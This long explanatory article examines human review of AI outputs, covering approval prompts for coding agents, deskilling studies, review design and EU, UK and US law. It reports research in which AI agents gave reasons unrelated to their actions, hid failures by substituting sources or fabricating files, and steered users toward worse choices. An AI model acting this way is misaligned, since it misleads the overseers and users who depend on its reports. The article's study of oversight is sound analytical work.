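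Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it judges dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and the testers caught only six that it would have allowed. If both had checked every command and either could block it, 943 would have been blocked, so adding a person to the automatic check would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

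Anthropic published these figures when it made auto mode the default, so it had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake would not have destroyed anything of their own, and developers may be more careful with their employer's database. The experiment also counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks safe ones. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real users could catch three times as many and still miss most of them.

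Users pay more attention to some requests than others. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections may mean that the user wanted a different feature, but they show that people don't approve everything by reflex. This fits Anthropic's finding, from a separate study of Claude Code, that people mostly decide what to build and leave the agent to decide how. A plan concerns the goal, whereas users see a permission prompt for a single technical step, often with little indication of why the agent needs it.

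Expertise may help people avoid delegating too much to AI. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying data science skills used the same agent to work on a company's hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions, so the amount completed would have been a misleading measure of performance on its own. Experts finished less, but they more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work.

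### Do agents make their own oversight harder?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the failure of approval prompts is part of a wider design problem. Developers judge agents mainly by their speed, accuracy and output, and leave oversight to users. Users must pursue their own goals while following the agent's plan, judging each step as an expert would and foreseeing its side effects. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them.

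The AI's own account of its work may also be unreliable. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what had driven their actions, or hid failures by substituting sources or fabricating files. They also describe experienced developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss the problem.

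Their most distinctive argument is that training could create a feedback loop that weakens review. Developers may use people's approvals as a sign that an agent has done well. If tired users approve plans because the plans sound confident and are easy to skim, training on those approvals could produce more such plans, which would make careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility and do not show that it has happened in a deployed agent.

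They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise, often as part of a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but point out that people rarely read such material closely and that an explanation can itself be wrong.

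The hardest objection is that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such alignment and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. The auto mode results complicate this reply, because a machine check already seems to work much better than a person for single commands. But that check was for destructive actions. Whether a farming cooperative should measure yield per hectare is a different kind of question, and a second AI reviewing that choice might share the first one's preference. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

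### Losing the skill to check

Agents may also weaken oversight over time by taking away the practice reviewers need. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument about factory and process control in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be good at the job. The first supervisors of an automated plant can draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors won't have that experience.

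The same could happen in an office. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, imagines a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing any, and asks when the lawyer would lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. That loss would matter even if the lawyer always had the AI, because noticing a missing clause takes much of the same knowledge as writing it.

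Some people may never acquire the skill. PPC Land reports a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a quiz about the concepts they had just used, compared with 67% for those who didn't, and finished only slightly faster. The trial shows that people can complete a task with AI and understand less of it, but not that they lost anything they already knew or that the difference would last after more practice.

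### The colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of skill loss among experienced professionals comes from Poland. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that began in late 2021 to use AI to find growths in the bowel. The AI marks suspicious areas on the video as the doctor examines the patient. The centres then used it for only some colonoscopies, so the researchers could compare how well doctors did without AI before and after its introduction.

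The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The share was 28.4% across 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived, and 22.4% across the 648 that doctors did without AI in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

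But the study was observational, and something other than the AI may have changed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The doctors were also busier, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Lost skill could explain part of that, but so could a change in patients or workload.

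A comparison group would help to separate these explanations. Measuring Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect requires one, but the Polish study compares the same centres at two times. If there had also been a six-point fall at similar centres without AI, the AI would probably not be the cause.

Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill practised thousands of times. The doctors may have kept the skill but become used to waiting for the AI's marks, and so searched the screen less actively when there were none. They would miss adenomas in either case, but an employer would need to know the cause, because a lapse of attention might disappear after a few days without the AI, while a lost skill could take much longer to rebuild.

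AI could also make people worse at a task while they are using it, even on the first day, before they have lost any skill. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled missed more of the difficult cancers with an automated aid than without it.

### Learning from working with AI

Practice with AI can also teach people when to trust it. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026) that most experiments give participants no chance to learn this. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no information about which answers had been right. Only ten of the 74 gave participants this feedback in at least one version of the task.

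Synergy was slightly positive when people got feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly negative when they didn't (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers.

| | Synergy with explanations (*g*) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| No feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

This may be because an explanation helps people only if they can find out whether the AI's answer was right. Someone who sees that an AI was wrong three times after mentioning a shadow on a scan can learn to distrust that explanation. Without feedback, a fluent explanation may only make the AI more convincing.

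Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. The results with both feedback and explanations come from only 24 effect sizes, and none of the studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the studies that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. But in three studies with data on individual cases, people learned to follow a better-performing AI more closely as they went on, provided the task gave them useful clues.

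People who learn when to trust an AI may still lose the ability to do the work themselves. A radiologist could learn that the software is unreliable on blurred scans while becoming worse at reading scans without it. Researchers would have to test people without the AI to find out whether they had also learned to do the work.

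## Which designs make human review more reliable?

A reviewer who is swayed by the AI's answer needs a different remedy from one who has no time to check it. Organisations can change what reviewers see and when, which cases they review, and how their work is arranged. Many of these changes reduce one kind of mistake but make another more common.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people's quick judgments so that they have to think about the case. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before researchers applied the idea to AI. With AI, the usual method is to make reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. This should prevent anchoring and give them something to compare the AI's answer with.

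Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) ran an early test in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

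When the AI was wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw its suggestion straight away and 27% for those in the forcing groups. Forcing therefore reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy. But it made almost no difference across all the meals (57% compared with 56%), so it must have lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people gave worse ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes.

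*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a trial with trainee teachers in China. They chose a teaching plan, and a reason for it, in 12 classroom scenarios. One group made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation, and the other saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were wrong, according to a panel of experts. On these, teachers who judged first were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the other group. When the recommendation was right, the two groups did about equally well (65.2% for those who judged first and 66.2% for the others). If that one-point loss is real, judging first raises overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. The trial cannot rule out a larger loss, which would raise that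 threshold.

### The heart-sound experiment

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making their own judgment first helps physicians cope with a malfunctioning AI. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For those last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, another clue that something was wrong.

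Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half, the judge-first group, listened and answered, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Average accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the judge-first group was less accurate than the group that saw the AI's answer first (52% compared with 65%). Tiredness probably did not cause the decline, because the judge-first group's initial answers did not become significantly less accurate. Their final answers did, because they switched to the AI's wrong answers.

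The experiment is weak evidence that judging first does harm, though it makes a large benefit in the last block unlikely. The effect of judging first varied significantly between blocks (*p* = 0.037), but a simple comparison of the two averages in the last block gives a *p* of about 0.09.

Participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their own answers had dropped by the third block, while their trust in the AI did not drop clearly until the fourth. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked about changes. Judging first can help only people willing to stand by their answer. That may be easier for a teacher who can point to a line in a written scenario than for a physician who thinks they heard a murmur.

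Making people do more work can also be no better than simply warning them. In an experiment in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices, such as a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings. Participants followed its steering 71.7% of the time with no warning and 53.7% when a warning appeared at the relevant moment. Among those who also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, not significantly better than with no warning. Each group had only 30 people, and the two warning groups did not differ significantly, so we can't conclude that the writing made the warning less effective.

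### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation helps a reviewer if it makes the AI's answer easier to check or its errors easier to spot. If a program highlights a 14 km route as the shortest across a network, anyone can add up the distances. But if a program labels a scan as showing an irregular shadow, the reviewer still has to read the scan.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested people on finding shortest paths and correcting spelling and grammar, tasks where they can check an explanation fairly directly. Participants got a full explanation of the AI's suggestion, a partial one meant to make them think for themselves, or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but full explanations reduced it more. Medical explanations are often harder to check. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a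 review of 45 studies, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust in AI but could also increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

The best kind of support may depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 students visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing picture in a pattern. The students got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. In a second experiment with visual puzzles, showing explanations, heatmaps or probabilities did not help significantly more than showing only the AI's answer.

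The results were very different for 80 students who answered verbal logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
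| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the language model's explanations, students accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. They did better than the AI's 60% but still missed more than half of its errors. A written argument may be easier to check when the question is itself an argument. But the two sets of experiments also used different models and explanations, so Cohen and colleagues cannot say which difference mattered.

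A confidence display is useful only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the logic questions, the language model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the display would have reassured people about those answers.

Another objection is that most explanations justify only one answer. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (2023) points out that this is true even of cognitive forcing designs, which delay the AI's recommendation but then explain only that recommendation. It proposes starting from the person's own hypotheses instead. For example, a doctor who suspects pneumonia could ask what in the X-ray supports or contradicts it, whatever diagnosis the software recommends.

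Explanations can also change decisions without giving people any information about the AI's errors. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, or with AI advice and a chart showing how biased the AI might be. People showed less ethnic and gender bias with the chart than when they decided alone, but were only marginally fairer than with advice and no chart. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so participants could not have used them to identify unfair recommendations. The chart may have worked by reminding people to be fair, and a written reminder on the screen might work equally well.

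### Two answers, or part of the task

If a single recommendation anchors people, showing two might make them compare the options. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on questions where the AI had low confidence. When the AI's top answer was right, people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points compared with working alone. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance. People tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right.

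The two answers helped most when they made checking easier, for example by pointing someone to one idea in a long text. On tedious questions, people were more likely to use a suggestion as a shortcut. Showing the answers in random order might reduce anchoring, but it would also hide which one the AI prefers, which is useful to know when the AI is usually right.

Dividing the work between people and AI is another way to stop people from simply accepting an answer. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis on generative AI linked this division to better results, while their earlier meta-analysis found no clear effect. Xu and colleagues had the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and answer those it was confident about. People answered the rest, about 20% of the total, and the AI combined the answers into a final one. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by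 10 on factual questions that required a search, but fell by 41.7 points on a set of difficult science questions.

The method did not help with detecting deception, because of how the AI divided the questions. When people had to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the AI produced smaller questions about gardening, and no one was asked whether the assistant was being deceptive. People who check only the parts the AI gives them may therefore first need to approve how it divides the question.

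### Sending people only some of the cases

Referring only some cases to reviewers saves them time, provided the right cases reach them. In what computer scientists call learning to defer, a system learns from data which cases to pass on. A simple version has four steps.

1. Collect cases with known right answers, and record what the AI and the reviewers each answered and how confident they were.
2. Convert the stated confidence into realistic probabilities. If the AI is right in only 70% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence, treat its 90% as 70%.
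3. Choose a rule, such as passing on every case where the corrected figure is below 65%.
4. Test the rule on cases that played no part in choosing it.

The second step is called calibration. In principle, the best rule compares the person with the AI on each case. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the reviewer would be right about case *x*, *a*(*x*) the probability that the AI would be right, *c* the cost of a review and *L* the loss from a wrong decision. Passing the case on pays if

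[*h*(*x*) − *a*(*x*)] × *L* > *c*.

An organisation therefore needs to know how often its reviewers are wrong on the cases they would be sent, which may be harder than average. Suppose an AI is right on 760 of 800 clear cases and 120 of 200 unclear ones, or 88% overall. If reviewers take over the unclear cases and get 75% of them right, overall accuracy rises to 91%. If they get only 55% right, it falls to 87%. A manager who assumed they would be right 90% of the time, as they are on ordinary cases, would expect 94% and might never find out that the real figure was lower.

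*READY or Not* (2026) presents READY, a method for deciding whether an AI agent is ready for use, in which the reviewers' success rate is either measured or stated openly as an assumption. Systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a READY result in which two systems' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's to reach the same 76% reliability.

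Deferring some questions to people barely improved accuracy in the experiments by Xu and colleagues. The AI alone got 68.9% of the questions right, and the best deferral rule raised this to 69.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule could have added at most 8.9 percentage points. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The participants were not experts and GPT-5-mini was a small model, so deferral might work better with other people or another model.

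Cohen and colleagues calculated a more promising result for their visual puzzles. Using the AI's answer when its top choice was well ahead of its second, and the person's answer otherwise, would have got 69.5% right, compared with 60% for the AI alone and 60.5% for people who saw its probabilities. But the calculation reused existing answers, and nobody has tested how people would behave if they received only the puzzles where the AI's top two choices were close.

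If only low-confidence cases go to reviewers, they never see the errors that the AI makes with high confidence. An organisation can estimate how many errors it is missing by also reviewing a random sample of confident cases, as the DWP does with low-risk Universal Credit requests. AI agents can also need human review for reasons other than low confidence. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) recommends spreading checks through long tasks and placing them before irreversible actions. An agent could then rewrite a draft without asking but would need permission to send it.

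### Seeded errors

Organisations can test reviewers with seeded errors, which are cases with a known wrong AI output placed in the workload to see whether reviewers catch them. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound experiment, Neely (2026) recommends this to any executive who relies on human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a seeded error could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

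Most review is hard to assess because nobody knows the right answers. Seeding solves this problem by planting cases whose answers are known, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its coding study.

A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a success rate of 80% on the test, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. A reviewer who rejects everything would catch all 20, so the test should also include outputs known to be correct. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate the reviewer's ability. The organisation must also remove every planted error before it affects anyone, including any the reviewer approves.

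Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop working once people have a reason to game it. Staff whose pay depended on catching seeded errors might learn to recognise the tests instead of getting better at finding real mistakes. Reporting results only for the whole team would reduce that incentive, but would not show who needs help.

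### A second reader

A second reviewer may notice what the first missed. In the study by Xu and colleagues, majority votes among the human participants were right 49.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% for individuals. In real review, the benefit depends on what happens when the two reviewers disagree.

In the earlier example, an AI is wrong in 2% of 10,000 cases, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but changes 2% of its correct outputs to wrong ones. The table adds a second, equally good reviewer who works independently.

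| Rule for overriding the AI | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 100 | 196 | −96 |
| Either of two can override | 150 | 388 | −238 |
| Both must agree to override | 50 | 4 | +46 |

When the AI is seldom wrong, requiring two reviewers to agree before overriding it makes review useful again, because two people rarely reject the same correct output. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, letting either reviewer override it would work best, gaining about 1,180 correct decisions compared with 840 for one reviewer. Real reviewers are less independent than assumed here because they tend to find the same cases hard, and they would be even less independent if the second could see the first one's verdict.

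### Workload, rotation and training

A better screen will not help much if reviewers have too little time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* treats badly designed work as a failure of oversight, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes that review can get worse when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. A caseload limit gives reviewers more time per case, but the employer must still deal with the excess cases. If each review takes 12 minutes and 60 cases arrive each day, one person can properly review 40 in eight hours. The employer must then hire someone else, let the queue grow or choose which 20 to leave unreviewed. Extra time also does not solve every problem, since automation bias was just as common among the pathology experts when they were not rushed.

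Mitchell and colleagues also propose enforced breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between different tasks or between work with and without AI. Reviewers should not benefit personally from approving an output, and employers should drop targets that reward volume. Most of these measures do not depend on tired reviewers noticing that they are tired. But the proposals draw on research about automation and attention, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people who oversee AI agents. Reviewers who change tasks often may also take longer to learn how a particular system fails.

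General training about AI errors has a poor record. The doctors in Pakistan who did worse with faulty ChatGPT recommendations had all taken such a course. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not reveal them. More specific training, which teaches reviewers which test exposes which fault, might help. Regular practice without the AI, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, might also preserve the knowledge needed to choose the right test.

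Reviewers may not learn from results just by seeing them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians could see that patients recovered at the same rate whatever their classification, but still treated the "sensitive" patients more often and judged the treatment more effective for them. The same happened in a second experiment, where the treatment had no effect. Feedback may therefore work better if someone adds up the results and shows reviewers the pattern.

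### Removing the reviewer

For some decisions, the best design may have no human reviewer. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians using it 81%, so their involvement made the results worse than the AI's alone. The organisation would instead test the AI before use, audit a random sample of its decisions and let people appeal. It could pay for the audits and appeals with the money saved on reviews.

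Audits can also detect a malfunction that individuals would miss. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to notice one, because they can monitor many cases at once. Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 2% to 6%. A reviewer who checks 50 cases a day would encounter about three errors a day instead of one, but even at the old rate, about one day in 13 would have three or more. In an audit of 500 random cases, the number of errors would rise from about ten to 30, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

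Even without a human reviewer, people still have to decide what counts as a right answer, though they can do so for a few hundred carefully chosen cases instead of every case in a queue. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor*, checking an AI means comparing its behaviour with something trusted, such as reliable labels or an authorised specification. If an auditor takes the right answers from another AI that makes the same mistakes, the audit will miss those mistakes.

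The stronger objection is that audits and appeals come after the decision, and many people never appeal. If an AI wrongly refused 200 people and 12% of them appealed, the rate for Medicare Advantage denials in 2023, appeals would correct at most 24 of the refusals. A reviewer who caught half of the errors would stop 100 refusals before they took effect.

An organisation can reserve human review for the decisions where a mistake does most harm. For example, it could let the AI approve claims but require a person to examine every proposed refusal. Testing, audit and appeal may be enough for expense claims, because an employer that wrongly rejects one can pay it the next month. But a patient wrongly sent home from a nursing facility may lose weeks of rehabilitation before an appeal succeeds.

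## What does the law require of human review?

Some laws require a person to review an AI's decisions as a safeguard. Others regulate only decisions that a machine makes by itself, so adding a reviewer takes the system outside the rules. If a few seconds of approval counts as a human decision, a lender under the second kind of law can pay someone to approve the computer's refusals instead of giving applicants the explanations and appeals required for automated decisions. This is much cheaper for the lender, and applicants lose their legal protection without getting a real review. Lawmakers and courts have therefore had to define how much a person must do before a decision counts as human.

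### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

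Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations an incentive to add token human review. The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that organisations cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that it is still unclear how much involvement is enough, and that it is almost impossible for outsiders to prove that a human really made a decision.

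The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the loophole in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers, such as banks, made the decisions.

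The European court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The European court also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had worked it out. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated even if a bank employee has real power to decide otherwise.

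The court did not define how strong the reliance must be. Neither a high refusal rate nor a low override rate is enough to show that the reliance was strong enough, because a bank's staff may have checked each file and agreed with the score.

### Oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate 2024 law, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These include safety components of regulated products and many systems used in listed areas, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems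 that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

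Article 14 also requires providers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they object that the Act asks only for awareness and gives the duty to the wrong party, or at least to only one of the parties that should have it. Workload, tiredness, training and the organisation of work all affect automation bias. The deployer controls most of these, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. The provider controls the interface, but might try to comply by adding a warning to a badly designed screen instead of improving the design. For example, a recruiter with 400 applications to review that day might see a line saying that AI can make mistakes.

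Laux and Ruschemeier argue that such a warning should not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The trial in Pakistan gives their argument some support, since even trained doctors did worse with faulty recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and both deployers and providers to be responsible for following it.

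A provider that feared a fine for automation bias might also overcorrect by making its system express doubt about every output. Reviewers would then reject more good advice, which would harm the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk deliberately because they were less concerned about people wrongly overruling an AI than about people wrongly following it.

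Enforcement will be difficult either way. One wrongly approved output does not prove automation bias, because careful reviewers also make mistakes, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would cost too much for most legal cases. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had been told and how quickly they approved each output.

Even experts may disagree about whether the reviewer was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from earlier research in which a provider treats a shortlist as unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The AI selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the test. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and an employer might reasonably see no unfairness in such a small difference. EU discrimination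 law relies more on context than on fixed ratios. A reviewer who approved this shortlist may have deferred to the AI or judged the case well.

Article 6(3) of the Act also exempts some systems in the listed areas from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk, and the provider itself decides whether they do. One exemption covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system meant only to support a decision can still sway it, and that the Act sets no standard for this review. But a system in a listed area is always high-risk if it profiles people, which means using their data to evaluate things such as their work performance or reliability. A program that scores job applicants would therefore normally remain covered, whatever the recruiter does.

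Human review that complies with the AI Act may not stop a decision from counting as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. A lender could train its reviewers, warn them about automation bias and give them full authority, but its loan refusals could still count as automated if the reviewers drew strongly on a score.

### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" any further, but ministers can make regulations about what counts.

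The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had already said in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* that reviewers must weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, not apply it routinely. It also expects them to consider other relevant factors and to have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

The new law, in force since February 2026, also makes automation easier. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. This weakens one incentive for token review, because a company no longer needs a reviewer or one of the old exceptions to make an ordinary automated decision lawful. But it could still use a token reviewer to avoid providing the safeguards.

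The Universal Credit arrangement would probably do well on this test. The employee who reviews a flagged request for an advance doesn't see the model's score, so any refusal must come from the employee's own reading of the file. This argument would be much weaker if the employee had only a few seconds to read the file.

### California's three conditions

California regulates automated decision-making through its consumer privacy law. PYMNTS's *California Gives Final Approval to New Regs on Use of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the rules received final approval in September 2025. They apply from 1 January 2027 and cover systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare.

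Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains how the rules define human involvement. The reviewer must

- know how to interpret and use the output,
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If a reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules don't cover the system, so the company doesn't have to notify people before using it, explain its output on request, or offer an opt-out or a human appeal. The opt-out and appeal requirements also have exceptions for some covered systems, including some hiring tools that assess only an applicant's ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate.

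A person who clicks "approve" without reading the file fails the second condition. But applicants can't see what the reviewer read, and a company that believes the rules don't apply to it has no reason to tell them it used a system. The people best placed to complain about a token review may therefore never learn that it happened.

### Colorado's presumption

In May 2026, Colorado replaced a broader 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses of any size and to nonprofits. It covers technology that "materially influences" an important decision about someone, meaning that its output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. A tool can therefore be covered even if a person always makes the decision. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) calls this test a "significantly lower threshold" than California's.

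The Colorado General Assembly excluded tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. This exclusion may cover some influential systems, since a reviewer who reads only an AI summary will not notice what it omits. Whether it does will depend largely on how strictly the state interprets "solely".

It is hard to show that a score influenced someone's decision, so the state's rules start from a presumption. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the text that the attorney general adopted on 19 November. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the state presumes that it influenced the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker

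- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority to conduct their own review, and
- had expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer's decision departed from the output also helps.

The rules include a hiring example in which a manager reviews candidates' work samples, interviews each candidate and sees an AI score for each. The state presumes that the scores influenced the choice because the manager saw them while deciding. The manager can probably rebut this with evidence of the review, such as interview notes and comments on the work samples. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else has no independent review to show as evidence.

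If the system is covered, the employer must tell a rejected candidate within 30 days what role it played. In an August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gave the example of an employer explaining that it weighted an AI score equally with interviewers' scores. A candidate who asks for more information must get it within 15 days. A candidate can also request a human review, which the employer must confirm within 10 days and complete within 45. AI may not assist in that review. This prevents the same score from anchoring a second person, but it also denies the reviewer help that might have improved the decision.

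A successful rebuttal removes these rights for that decision. But evidence of a careful review does not prove that the score had no effect. The manager may have seen a score of 40 out of 100 before the interview and marked the candidate down for hesitations that would have seemed trivial in someone who scored 90. The interview notes would still look like independent judgment. The estate agents swayed by false listing prices also thought they had relied on the houses themselves.

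Each law would treat the two versions of the manager differently. The table assumes that both work for a company large enough for California's rules to apply and that the AI scores candidates from their personal data.

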